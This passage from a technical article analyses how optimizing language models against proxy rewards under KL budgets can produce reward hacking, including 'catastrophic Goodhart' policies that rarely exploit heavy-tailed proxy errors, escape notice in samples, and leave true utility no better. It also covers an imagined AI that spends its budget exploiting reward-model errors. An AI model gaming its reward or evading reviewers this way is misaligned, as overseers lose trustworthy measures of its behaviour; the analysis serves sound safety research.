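If bad outputs have the same distribution of proxy scores as the rest, tilting doesn't change their rate, however large the divergence. Between this case and the worst case, the change depends on how strongly the bad event is associated with a high score. Suppose that scores under the base policy are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, that tilting uses 10 nats (β = 0.22), and that the scores of bad outputs have the same spread but a different average. If that average is one standard deviation higher, a one-in-a-million event rises to about 88 in a million. If it is two higher, the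 event rises to nearly 0.8%, and if it is one lower, the event becomes 88 times rarer. These rates are all below the 2.2% that a quantilizer with the same divergence could reach, and far below the worst case of 76%.

A developer can rely on such figures only if the bad outputs' scores are known, but the most worrying outputs may be ones nobody has scored. In the trading example, an optimizer that selects only for profit will find the crash plans without needing to represent crashes.

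Safety filters can create the same problem. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that draw many outputs, discard those a learned safety model rejects, and return the remaining output with the highest reward. Some unsafe outputs pass the filter, and the paper calls their share contamination. If these outputs also tend to have high rewards, drawing more outputs makes the system return unsafe ones more often, which the paper calls amplification. Limiting how far the final policy can concentrate on a few of the outputs that pass the filter limits amplification but does not remove the contamination.

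A ceiling on the probability of a crash also limits the expected damage if the worst possible crash has a known cost. At $1 billion per crash, a 1-nat budget allows up to $95 million in expected damage per plan, compared with about $2,700 for a quantilizer with the same divergence. Without a known maximum loss, the expected damage also depends on how quickly the probability of a loss falls as its size grows.

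## Expected values under a KL budget when tails are light

Two base policies with the same average loss can respond very differently to optimization. Suppose one trading policy loses $1 billion on one plan in a million and nothing on the rest, while another's losses follow an exponential distribution. Both lose $1,000 per plan on average. Under a KL budget of 1 nat, optimization can raise the first policy's average loss to $95 million, but the second's to only about $3,100.

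### The Donsker–Varadhan inequality

Both limits follow from an inequality named after the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. For any quantity f attached to outputs, any λ > 0, and any policy P within a KL budget of D,

E_P[f] ≤ (D + log E_Q[exp(λf)]) / λ

To prove it, tilt the base policy by exp(λf) and call the result Q_λ. Averaging the logarithm of P/Q_λ over outputs of P gives

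KL(P‖Q_λ) = KL(P‖Q) − λ E_P[f] + log E_Q[exp(λf)]

The left-hand side is never negative and KL(P‖Q) is at most D, so rearranging gives the inequality. This is the calculation used to solve the penalized problem, with f in place of the proxy reward and λ in place of 1/β.

Every λ gives a valid bound, so the best λ is the one that gives the lowest bound. A larger λ shrinks D/λ but gives more weight to the largest values of f. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average of exp(λf) is 1/(1 − λ) when λ is below 1. At D = 1 the best choice is λ = 0.682, which gives a bound of (1 + 1.146)/0.682 = 3.15, the figure behind the $3,100. No tighter bound is possible, because the tilted policy Q_0.682 has a divergence of 1 nat and an average of 3.15.

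The inequality is informative only if f has a light upper tail, meaning that the average of exp(λf) is finite for some positive λ. If the upper tail is heavy, the right-hand side is infinite for every positive λ.

Theorem 2 of Kwa and colleagues shows that when tails are light, a bounded KL divergence implies a bounded average, and the average returns to its base value as the divergence goes to zero. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality also shows that when f has a finite variance and the budget is small enough, the largest possible shift in the average is close to the standard deviation of f times √(2D).

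### The square-root bound

For some distributions the square-root formula holds at every budget. A quantity is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every λ,

log E_Q[exp(λ(f − E_Q[f]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2

A Gaussian with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality. Substituting the condition into the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives

E_P[f] − E_Q[f] ≤ D/λ + λσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2D)/σ, where its two terms are equal, and the bound becomes

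E_P[f] − E_Q[f] ≤ σ√(2D)

In a later version of the paper, Mroueh and Apoorva Nitsure apply this bound to the rewards of language models. The bound depends only on the reward's tails under the base policy, so a better training algorithm cannot exceed it. The original version, by Mroueh alone, also cites a converse. If no policy raises the average of f by more than σ√(2D), where D is that policy's divergence, then f satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition for every positive λ.

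For somewhat heavier tails, called sub-gamma, the bound rises to σ√(2D) + cD, where c describes how slowly the tail falls. The exponential distribution with mean 1 is sub-gamma with σ = c = 1. The table compares the largest possible increases in the average for two distributions with standard deviation 1.

| KL budget (nats) | Gaussian | Exponential | Sub-gamma bound for the exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
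| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.15 | 2.41 |
| 10 | 4.47 | 12.6 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 105 | 114 |

At large budgets the exponential average rises almost in proportion to D. Mroueh suggests that a base policy whose rewards have fatter tails would therefore leave more room for improvement. But if the fatter tail comes from the proxy's errors, the extra gain in proxy reward would be error.

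The parameter σ can be much larger than the standard deviation. The loss of $1 billion on one plan in a million has a standard deviation of $1 million. Using that for σ would give a limit of $1.4 million at 1 nat, but the true worst case is $95 million. For a quantity that stays within a range of width b, σ = b/2 is always safe. Here that is $500 million, which gives a valid but loose limit of $707 million. A developer who estimated σ from a few thousand plans would probably see no crash and conclude that the losses do not vary.

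### Limits on gains and losses

Taking f to be the proxy reward limits how much optimization can raise it. Taking f to be −V limits how much true utility can fall:

E_P[V] ≥ E_Q[V] − σ_V√(2D)

This holds if V has a sub-Gaussian lower tail with parameter σ_V, meaning that very bad outputs are extremely rare under the base policy. It requires no assumption about the error or how the optimizer works. If V is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, even an optimizer that minimizes V can lower its mean by at most 4.47 with a budget of 10 nats, and the same limit applies to improvements.

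This kind of bound can be much stronger than the quantilizer's when a cost is known to have a light tail. For a quantilizer with a divergence of 10 nats, the general guarantee allows the expected cost to grow by a factor of up to 22,000. If the cost is exponential under the base policy, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality limits the growth to a factor of 13.6 for every policy within 10 nats, including that quantilizer. The quantilizer's guarantee is weaker because it must hold for every cost with the same average under the base policy.

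### Gaussian utility and Gaussian error

These limits do not determine how much of a gain in proxy reward is a gain in true utility. Suppose that, under the base policy, true utility and error are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 2. The proxy reward is their sum, so its variance is 1 + 4 = 5, and with a budget of 10 nats its expected value can rise by up to √5 × √20 = 10.

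The policy that achieves this tilts the base policy by exp(2U), which is exp(2V) × exp(2X). Because V and X are independent, each factor affects only its own part of the reward. Tilting a Gaussian variable f by exp(2f) raises its mean by twice its variance, so mean utility rises by 2 and mean error by 8. Error therefore accounts for four fifths of the apparent improvement and uses 8 of the 10 nats.

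Optimizing V directly could raise utility by 4.47 with the same budget. Optimizing the proxy achieves a fraction of that gain equal to the proxy's correlation with V, 0.447. The gain still grows with the square root of the budget, so a gain of 4 would take 40 nats.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the corresponding result for individual outputs. When utility and error are independent Gaussians with mean 0, outputs with a proxy reward of u have an average utility of u times utility's share of the variance, which is one fifth in this example. They call the shortfall regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A quantilizer that uses 10 nats of KL in this example raises the proxy reward by 9.3 and utility by 1.9, the same ratio as with tilting.

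### When utility grows without limit

Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues extends this beyond Gaussians. It states that if the proxy has a continuous distribution, its two parts, V and X, are both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the expected utility of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty β goes to zero.

The printed proof is only a sketch. It divides the optimized policy's outputs at their median proxy reward and claims that the upper half has at least the average utility of the whole. It then sets that average to infinity, which is the result to be proved. The theorem also omits two assumptions: that V and X are independent, which is acknowledged in the paper's discussion section, and that the average of exp(U/β) is finite for every β.

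These added assumptions allow a short proof. The tilting factor is exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). If X is independent of V, the second factor has the same average at every level of utility, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The optimized policy therefore has the same distribution of utility as if developers had optimized V directly with the same β. For any level c, tilting by V multiplies the odds of a utility above c + 1, relative to one below c, by at least exp(1/β). This factor grows without limit as β shrinks, so almost all the probability ends up above c. Tilting also raises the average utility of the outputs that remain below c, so they cannot pull the overall average down indefinitely. Since c can be as high as we like, expected utility grows without limit as β shrinks.

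The argument also shows that independent error doesn't lower expected utility below its base value at any β for which a best policy exists. The only harm is that part of the KL budget goes toward raising the error instead of utility.

The second missing assumption matters. Suppose utility V is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and error X is exponential with mean 1, which counts as light-tailed. The penalized problem then has a best policy only when β is above 1, and that policy raises utility by 1/β. With a budget of 10 nats, the error rises by about 12 and utility by 0.92. With 100 nats, the error rises by about 104 and utility by 0.99. The gain in utility always stays below 1, even though the error is independent and light-tailed. There is no such ceiling when the error's tail falls faster than every exponential, as a Gaussian's does.

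Theorem 6 makes such a requirement explicit. It models optimization as keeping only outputs whose proxy reward is at least t, as a quantilizer does, and assumes that Pr(X > t + 1)/Pr(X > t) goes to zero as t grows. For the exponential distribution this ratio is always 0.37, so the theorem does not apply. If the condition holds, and if V is independent of X and has a finite mean and no upper limit, then the average utility of the selected outputs grows without limit as t grows, whatever the shape of V's tail.

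In the proof, an output with utility below c needs an error above t − c to pass the threshold t, while an output with utility above c + 1 can pass with an error just above t − c − 1. When t is high, errors above t − c are so much rarer than errors above t − c − 1 that nearly all the selected outputs have utility above c + 1.

### Error that depends on utility

Independence is a strong assumption. It requires the proxy's errors to be as large and as frequent on excellent outputs as on poor ones. Developers choose a proxy because it tracks utility in familiar cases, but the outputs that earn extreme scores may be unfamiliar in ways that affect both utility and error.

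Kwa and colleagues test a weaker assumption in a footnote. Suppose utility V is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The error is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility, so the proxy U is unbiased. They consider how the average utility of outputs with U ≥ t changes as t grows.

Direct calculation gives a limit of 1, not the 0 stated in the footnote. An output can reach a high threshold t either with a utility above t and no error, which has probability roughly exp(−t²/2), or with a utility between −1 and 1 and a large error, which has probability roughly exp(−(t − 1)²/8). The second is far more common when t is large. In the second case, an output with utility v needs an error of at least t − v, which has probability roughly proportional to exp(tv/4 − v²/8). As t grows, this increasingly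 favors the highest v in the range, so utility concentrates near 1. The average utility is about 0.77 at t = 20 and 0.96 at t = 100. Exponential tilting leads to the same limit.

A limit of 1 is better than the base policy's average of 0, so this is not catastrophic Goodhart. But the example shows that an unbiased, light-tailed error does not guarantee unlimited utility. If the error had the same Gaussian distribution at every level of utility, average utility would be 4.05 at t = 20 and would keep rising. Here it levels off because the best outputs have no error. Without positive errors to raise their proxy scores, they score below mediocre outputs that the proxy overrates.

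Dependence can also make optimization harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study Gaussian utility and error that may be correlated. If their variances are a and b and their covariance is c, utility's share of a high proxy reward is

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that utility varies more than error. Under this assumption, the covariance can't be negative enough to outweigh a, so the share stays positive. In this case, which they call benign, utility keeps rising, although its correlation with the proxy among the selected outputs goes to zero.

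In the earlier example, the error varied more than utility, with a = 1 and b = 4. The share is negative whenever c is below −1. At c = −1.5, a correlation of −0.75, the share is −1/4, so a budget of 10 nats raises the proxy reward by 6.3 and lowers utility by 1.6. This loss grows in proportion to √D. It stays within the general limit, which is 4.47 at 10 nats, but that limit also grows with the budget.

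### Overoptimization in experiments

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how true utility changes as a language model moves away from its base policy. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used the score from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as V. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model, trained smaller proxy reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on 90,000 of them, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and recorded the gold score.

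The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to √KL. The gold score rose at first and then fell. With d = √KL, and with constants a and b fitted separately for each method, the gain in gold score followed

d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

d(a − bd) for best-of-n

The researchers chose the second formula using values of n up to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results for n = 60,000, about 10 nats. According to the reinforcement-learning formula, the gold score falls back to its starting value at 7.4 times the KL divergence at which it peaks. For best-of-n, the factor is 4. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their gold scores declined more slowly. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

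A KL penalty did not improve this trade-off. It raised the proxy score reached at a given divergence, but the gold score depended only on the divergence, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

The reinforcement-learning formula also describes methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured utility with GPT-4's judgments and found that the formula fit the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

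Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They derive the σ√(2D) bound from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality and add a second limit. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different responses, and nothing in it helps to choose among the others. If true rewards are independent Gaussian draws, the gain in utility is at most

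σ√(2 min(D, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the second limit takes over at 13.3 nats. A hundred times as much data raises it by only about a third, to 17.9 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew with √(log M), which explained 95% to 99% of its variation. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well. Their bound levels off at large budgets but never falls, so it can explain a plateau in utility but not a decline.

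Independent Gaussian error cannot explain the decline either, because the gold score would then rise whenever the proxy score did. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves the policy away from the responses the reward model was trained on and toward ones where the proxy and gold scores are less closely linked. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

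Kwa and colleagues also conclude that error and utility are dependent, since the open reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed. They suggest that responses with large errors may have features that raise the proxy score but that people dislike. A fixed correlation between Gaussian utility and error would not reproduce the curves, because utility would only rise or only fall. The relationship has to change as scores become more extreme, as in the example of length. Kwa and colleagues also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, which could explain the curves without dependence.

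## Why heavy-tailed error defeats a KL budget

If the proxy's error has a heavy tail, a policy can reach any average proxy reward at any KL divergence above zero. Such a policy behaves like the base policy almost all the time, but in very rare cases it produces an output with an enormous score. Kwa and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that such policies exist.

### The proof of Theorem 1

Suppose the proxy reward U has a heavy upper tail and a finite mean μ under the base policy. Pick a constant c and a threshold t larger than c. The new policy, P_t, gives the outputs that score above t a total probability of c/t. It leaves relative odds unchanged within that group and within the rest, so its density ratio takes only two values:

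(c/t) / Q(U > t) for outputs that score above t

(1 − c/t) / (1 − Q(U > t)) for all other outputs

Compared with the base policy, P_t moves a probability of c/t − Q(U > t) from the low group to the high group. The high group's average score is more than t and the low group's is at most μ, so

E_P[U] − μ > (c/t − Q(U > t)) × (t − μ)

As t grows, the right-hand side approaches c, because t × Q(U > t) goes to zero for any quantity with a finite mean. The average reward therefore rises by at least about c.

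The KL divergence has one term for each group:

KL(P_t‖Q) = (c/t) log( (c/t) / Q(U > t) ) + (1 − c/t) log( (1 − c/t) / (1 − Q(U > t)) )

The second term is negative, since the low group loses probability. In the first term, c/t is less than 1, so replacing it with 1 inside the logarithm can only make the term larger. This gives

KL(P_t‖Q) < c × log(1/Q(U > t)) / t

The proof uses the heavy tail only in its last step. Because the tail is heavy, for any a > 0, Q(U > t) is greater than exp(−a·t) once t is large enough. Then log(1/Q(U > t)) is less than a·t, so the divergence is less than c·a. Since a can be as small as we like, the divergence goes to zero as t grows. The argument works for every c, which proves the theorem.

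A reward of t needs to occur only c/t of the time to raise the average by c. Making it that common adds about log(1/Q(U > t)) nats of KL divergence per occurrence, and under a heavy tail this amount grows more slowly than t.

### A Pareto example and the exponential border

Suppose that proxy scores exceed t with probability t⁻³, for t of 1 or more. This Pareto distribution has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87, and its scores above t average 1.5t. With c = 10, the policy P_t therefore raises the average by about 15. At t = 1,000, the high group's probability rises from one in a billion to 1%, and the divergence is

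0.01 × ln(10⁷) + 0.99 × ln 0.99 = 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.151 nats

The table shows the same calculation at higher thresholds and for two other distributions, the stretched exponential exp(−√(2x)) and the exponential exp(−x). For these two, c = 10 raises the average by about 10.

| Threshold t | Probability of a score above t under P_t | KL, Pareto | KL, stretched exponential | KL, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
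| 1,000 | 1% | 0.151 | 0.391 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.134 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00029 | 0.014 | 10.00 |

In the last row, the Pareto average rises by 17 standard deviations at a KL divergence of only 0.00029 nats. If the scores were Gaussian with the same standard deviation, the average could rise by at most 0.02 standard deviations at that divergence.

The exponential distribution is the border between light and heavy tails because log(1/Q(U > t)) is exactly t. For a fixed gain, doubling the threshold t halves how often the policy must produce a high score but doubles the KL divergence each one adds, so a gain of c takes about c nats however large t is. For a Gaussian, the KL divergence per high score grows like t²/2, so the same gain takes more nats at higher thresholds.

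Letting c grow with t makes the average reward go to infinity while the divergence goes to zero. With c = √t in the Pareto example, a threshold of one million gives a gain of 1,500 with a divergence of 0.034 nats. A threshold of one trillion gives a gain of 1.5 million with a divergence of 0.00007 nats.

The average can even be infinite at a fixed divergence. *What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) shows that every KL ball around a heavy-tailed distribution, however small, contains distributions without a finite mean. Around an exponential distribution, a finite divergence essentially requires a finite mean. In the Pareto example, a second Pareto distribution with tail 1/t has an infinite mean, but its divergence from the first is only 0.90 nats. A policy that draws its scores from the second distribution 1% of the time, and otherwise follows the base policy, has an infinite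 average and a divergence of at most 0.009 nats.

The basic result predates its use in AI. In *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, Breuer and Csiszár (2013) studied how much a portfolio could lose on average if the true distribution of market conditions differed from the estimated one by at most a given KL divergence. They proved that if the average of exp(λ × loss) is infinite for every positive λ, the worst-case expected loss is infinite for every divergence limit above zero. Their proof caps the losses, tilts the capped distribution slightly, then raises the cap while reducing the tilt.

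Ordinary sampling can have a similar effect. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, consider a program that draws n scores from a distribution with the tail exp(−x^θ), where θ is less than 1. It returns the highest score with probability c/log n, and otherwise returns one at random. The mutual information between its choice and the scores, which is a KL divergence, stays close to c nats as n grows, but the expected score grows without limit, at least as fast as (log n)^(1/θ − 1).

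### Language models

Theorem 1 is about a distribution of scores, but a language model chooses one token at a time. Theorem 3 of Kwa and colleagues covers this case under two assumptions that language models normally satisfy. The first is that each token leads to exactly one new state, which is the text so far plus that token. The second is that the score depends only on the finished response.

The proof multiplies the base probability of each whole response by one of two density ratios, depending on whether the response's score is above t. Responses with the same score keep their relative odds, so the divergence between the two distributions of responses equals the divergence between the two distributions of scores. The probability of each next token is the total new probability of all responses that begin with the current text followed by that token, divided by the total new probability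 of all responses that begin with the current text. Sampling tokens with these probabilities reproduces the reweighted distribution of responses exactly, and the divergence for a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token.

The first assumption fails for many agents. A trading agent can choose to buy a risky asset but can't choose for its price to rise. The construction then works only if *expected* profit is heavy-tailed across the plans the agent could choose. A heavy tail in profits that comes only from luck isn't enough.

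A language model's scores have a maximum, so the divergence needed for a given gain can't be reduced all the way to zero. But the maximum may be too high to matter. If the Pareto scores were capped at 1,000, a gain of 10 would still require only 0.15 nats.

These policies are hard to recognize from a sample of their outputs. At a threshold of one million, P_t produces a high-scoring output once in 100,000 outputs, so someone who read 10,000 of them would have a 90% chance of seeing no high-scoring ones. An automatic log of proxy scores would make such an output easy to spot, but only after the policy had produced it.

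### Catastrophic Goodhart

Corollary 1 applies when, under the base policy, the proxy reward has a finite mean and is heavy-tailed because of its error, while true utility is light-tailed. There are then policies whose KL divergence from the base policy goes to zero and whose expected proxy reward goes to infinity, while their expected utility approaches a value no higher than the base policy's. This outcome is called catastrophic Goodhart. The corollary does not require error and utility to be independent.

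Average utility returns to its base value because utility has a light tail. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality limits how far the average can rise, and this limit goes to zero as the divergence does. If utility is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, its average can change by at most 0.55 at the Pareto example's first threshold, 0.20 at the second and 0.02 at the third, while the average proxy reward rises by about 15 each time. The inequality gives no finite limit for the proxy reward. If utility has a light upper tail but a heavy lower one, a small divergence doesn't prevent its average from falling far below the base value.

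The name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses one skill while learning another, and does not refer to a global catastrophe. Whether ending up no better than the base policy is harmful depends on the base policy. If training was supposed to make an unsafe model safe, the resulting model is still unsafe.

The corollary shows that such policies exist, but a policy with a high proxy reward need not be one of them. Suppose utility and error are independent, utility is Gaussian as before, and the budget is 10 nats. A policy could use 0.02 nats to raise average error by 15 and the other 9.98 to raise average utility by 4.47, nearly the most the budget allows. It could also reach any higher proxy reward by raising the threshold for the error.

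Kwa and colleagues nevertheless expect an optimizer with a fixed budget to neglect utility. They imagine an AI that can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits errors in the proxy, and how large those errors are. Suppose the largest errors it can exploit are those above one million in the Pareto example. If it used all 10 nats on them, it could produce them about 25% of the time. Moving one nat to quality would raise utility by 1.4 but lower the expected error by about 37,000, so an optimizer that maximizes only the sum of utility and error would move almost none of its budget to quality.

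For some objectives, every nearly optimal policy shows catastrophic Goodhart. Suppose training maximizes a bounded, increasing function of the average proxy reward, minus β times the KL divergence. Policies can approach the objective's highest possible value only if their average proxy reward grows without limit and their KL divergence goes to zero, and their utility must then return to that of the base policy.

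### Why the penalized problem has no solution

The ordinary penalized objective, E_P[U] − β KL(P‖Q), has no best policy when the reward is heavy-tailed. For any β and c, the objective is at least about μ + c at the policy P_t once t is large enough. Exponential tilting doesn't give a best policy either, because its normalizing constant Z is infinite. In the Pareto example, exp(U/β) grows exponentially with the score, while the probability of the score falls only as a power. Breuer and Csiszár prove that the penalized objective is bounded above exactly when Z is finite.

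Capping the scores ensures that an optimal policy exists, but that policy may be very different from the base policy. Suppose every score above 1,000 in the Pareto example counts as 1,000, and β = 1. The base policy produces outputs at the cap with a probability of one in a billion, but tilting multiplies their weight by e^1000. The optimal policy therefore chooses them 99.7% of the time, and its divergence from the base policy is about 20.7 nats. Its penalized reward is about 979, compared with about 11 for P_t at the same threshold with c = 10.

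Kwa and colleagues also think a penalized objective is more likely to drive up both the reward and the divergence than to drive the divergence to zero. In the first case, Corollary 1 no longer determines the utility, which depends on what the highest-scoring outputs are like.

### Keeping only the highest scores

Theorem 5 gives an answer for independent error. Like Theorem 6, it models optimization as keeping only outputs with a proxy reward of at least t. The theorem makes three assumptions about utility V and error X, which are independent:

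- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, meaning that the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely as a single error to exceed a very high level. This is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and it means that a very large sum usually comes from one very large error.
- For some p greater than 1, t^p × Pr(V > t)/Pr(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, so that V has a much lighter upper tail than X.

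Under these assumptions, the average utility of the selected outputs returns to its base value as t grows.

An output with utility v passes the threshold t if its error X is at least t − v. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of utility v by a factor proportional to Pr(X > t − v)/Pr(X > t). At t = 100, one extra unit of utility makes an output about 10⁴³ times as likely to pass if the error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The factor is 2.72 if the error is exponential with mean 1, and only 1.03 if the error has the t⁻³ Pareto tail, so in the Pareto case selection barely favors better outputs.

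The full proof has to show that extreme utilities, where this factor is not close to 1, don't have a large effect. It divides the range of utility into four regions, using a boundary h(t) that grows slowly with t. Utilities below −h(t) are too rare to matter. Nearly all the probability lies between −h(t) and h(t), where the factor is close to 1. Between h(t) and t − h(t), an output passes only if both utility and error are fairly large, which is much less likely than one huge error. Above t − h(t), an output can pass with little or no error, but utility's lighter tail makes such outputs too rare to affect the average.

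The next table shows the average for Gaussian utility with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and independent error with the t⁻³ tail.

| Threshold t | Fraction of outputs kept | KL divergence (nats) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.5% | 2.4 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 4.5 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6.8 | 0.31 |
| 100 | one in a million | 13.8 | 0.03 |

Moderate selection raises utility, and stronger selection undoes the gain. Independent heavy-tailed error can therefore produce a rise and fall in utility like the one Gao and colleagues measured, but it can't take utility below its base value.

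El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find the same pattern when utility is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. As the threshold increases, average utility rises and then falls back to 0.5. With exponential error it levels off instead, at about 0.90 if the error averages 0.1.

### When utility is heavy-tailed too

If utility also has a heavy tail, a small KL divergence doesn't limit its average either. Policies with almost no divergence can then have arbitrarily high average utility with ordinary error, arbitrarily high average error with ordinary utility, or arbitrarily high averages of both. If the error has a heavy lower tail, average utility can go to infinity while average error goes to minus infinity. Predicting which outcome will occur requires assumptions about how the optimizer selects outputs and how utility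 and error are related.

Suppose again that the error and utility are independent and that the optimizer keeps outputs with a proxy reward of at least t. The error has the tail t⁻³, and utility has a Pareto tail with a different power.

| Tail of utility | Average utility under the base policy | Average utility of selected outputs for large t |
|---|---|---|
| t⁻⁵ | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| t⁻⁴ | 1.33 | 2.67 |
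| t^(−3.5) | 1.40 | about 1.4 × √t |
| t⁻³ | 1.50 | about 0.75 × t |
| t⁻² | 2.00 | about 2 × t |

Only the first row meets the conditions of Theorem 5. In the second, utility's tail is lighter than the error's by exactly one power of t, and average utility approaches twice its base value. In the third, the error still has the heavier tail, yet average utility grows without limit. At t = 10,000, only about one selected output in 100 scores high because of its utility, but the utility of those outputs is high enough to bring the average to about 140. In the last row, utility has the heavier tail by exactly one power of t, and average error approaches twice its base value.

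El-Mhamdi and Hoang study this case through the correlation between utility and the proxy among the selected outputs. If utility has the heavier tail, the correlation goes to 1. According to their theorem, the correlation is negative whenever the error has the heavier tail, but their formula for its constant has the required sign only if the two powers differ by more than one. With a smaller difference, as in the third row, the correlation is positive.

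When the error depends on utility, optimization can push average utility below the base policy's average. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, utility is exponential with mean 1, the error has a Pareto tail overall, and outputs with lower utility tend to have larger errors. If the tail is t⁻³, outputs with a proxy reward above 100 have an average utility of about one millionth, close to the minimum of zero. In this example, a lighter tail of t⁻⁴ makes that average even smaller, because an error of a given size then implies a lower utility.

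El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where utility goes to minus infinity even though the error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of utility. The error's upper tail is slightly heavier for worse outputs, and at very high thresholds this difference determines which outputs pass. Comparing the error's mean or variance across good and bad outputs would not reveal the danger.

### Heavy-tailed harm

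The construction in Theorem 1 works for any heavy-tailed quantity, including the harm an output does. If harm is heavy-tailed under the base policy, every KL budget above zero permits unlimited expected harm, even when the base policy's average harm is small.

Suppose a base trading policy loses $1,000 per plan on average. If its losses are exponential, a budget of 1 nat limits the optimized policy's average loss to about $3,100. If the losses instead have a Pareto tail with power −3 and the same average, the policy in the last row of the first table raises the average loss to about $11,000 at 0.00029 nats, and a budget of 1 nat doesn't limit the average loss at all.

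This can happen even when the proxy is not heavy-tailed. Suppose the proxy gives one extra point to plans that lose more than $667 million, perhaps because they resemble very profitable ones, and scores all other plans equally. The base policy chooses such a plan with probability 10⁻¹⁸, and the average loss from these plans is $1 billion. With a penalty of β = 0.03, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for Reddit summaries, exponential tilting makes them 3 × 10¹⁴ times as likely. The optimized policy then chooses one about three times in 10,000, for an expected loss of about $300,000 per plan, even though its KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.01 nats.

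A probability of 10⁻¹⁸ is too small to measure directly, so a developer would have to infer it from the shape of the tail. Kruse and colleagues point out that limited data rarely show which heavy-tailed distribution is correct. A sample of ordinary losses may therefore not show whether the worst case under a KL budget is modest or infinite.

The quantilizer's bound still holds because the average loss under the base policy is finite. A quantilizer with a divergence of 0.00029 nats can raise the average loss from $1,000 to at most $1,000.29. At 1 nat, the limit is $2,718 for any distribution of losses and $1,396 for this Pareto distribution.

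## Constraints that hold under heavier tails

KL budgets fail on heavy-tailed losses because they constrain only the logarithm of the density ratio. Constraining a power of the ratio more tightly limits extreme increases in an output's probability, and higher powers keep average losses limited under heavier tails.

### The chi-squared bound

The chi-squared divergence charges for the ratio itself:

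χ²(P‖Q) = E_P[P/Q] − 1 = E_Q[(P/Q − 1)²]

Let f be any quantity with average μ under the base policy. Since P/Q − 1 averages zero under Q, subtracting μ from f changes nothing, and

E_P[f] − μ = E_Q[(P/Q − 1)(f − μ)]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. Therefore

E_P[f] − μ ≤ √(χ²(P‖Q) × Var_Q(f))

The chi-squared bound needs only a finite variance under the base policy. The trading losses in the earlier example have a Pareto tail of power −3, an average of $1,000 and a standard deviation of $577. A quantilizer with a KL divergence of 1 nat has a chi-squared divergence of e − 1, or 1.72. Any policy with a chi-squared divergence of at most 1.72 has an average loss of at most $1,757, while a KL budget of 1 nat sets no limit on the average loss. A policy reaches $1,757 if its density ratio is linear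 in the loss f, 1 + s(f − μ), with s set so that the chi-squared divergence is 1.72.

The chi-squared divergence is also large for the policies that defeat a KL budget. As the threshold in the Pareto construction rises from 1,000 to 10,000 and then to one million, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, but the chi-squared divergence grows from 100,000 to one million and then to 100 million.

If a bad event has probability q₀ under the base policy, its indicator has variance q₀(1 − q₀), so a chi-squared limit lets the event's probability rise by at most about √(χ² × q₀). A 1% quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 99. A policy limited only to that divergence can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 1%. The quantilizer itself can raise it to at most 0.01%, while a policy limited only to the quantilizer's KL divergence can raise it to 38%. Making the event 100 times rarer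 in the base policy lowers the chi-squared limit on its probability by a factor of 10.

### Rényi divergences and the remaining tails

A Pareto tail t^(−a) has finite variance only if a is above 2. With a = 1.5, the average is 3. Raising the probability of scores above one million from one in a billion to one in 100,000 lifts the average to about 33, with a chi-squared divergence of only 0.1. At a threshold of one trillion, the same gain requires a divergence of 0.0001.

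Rényi divergences, named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, allow other powers. For an order α above 1,

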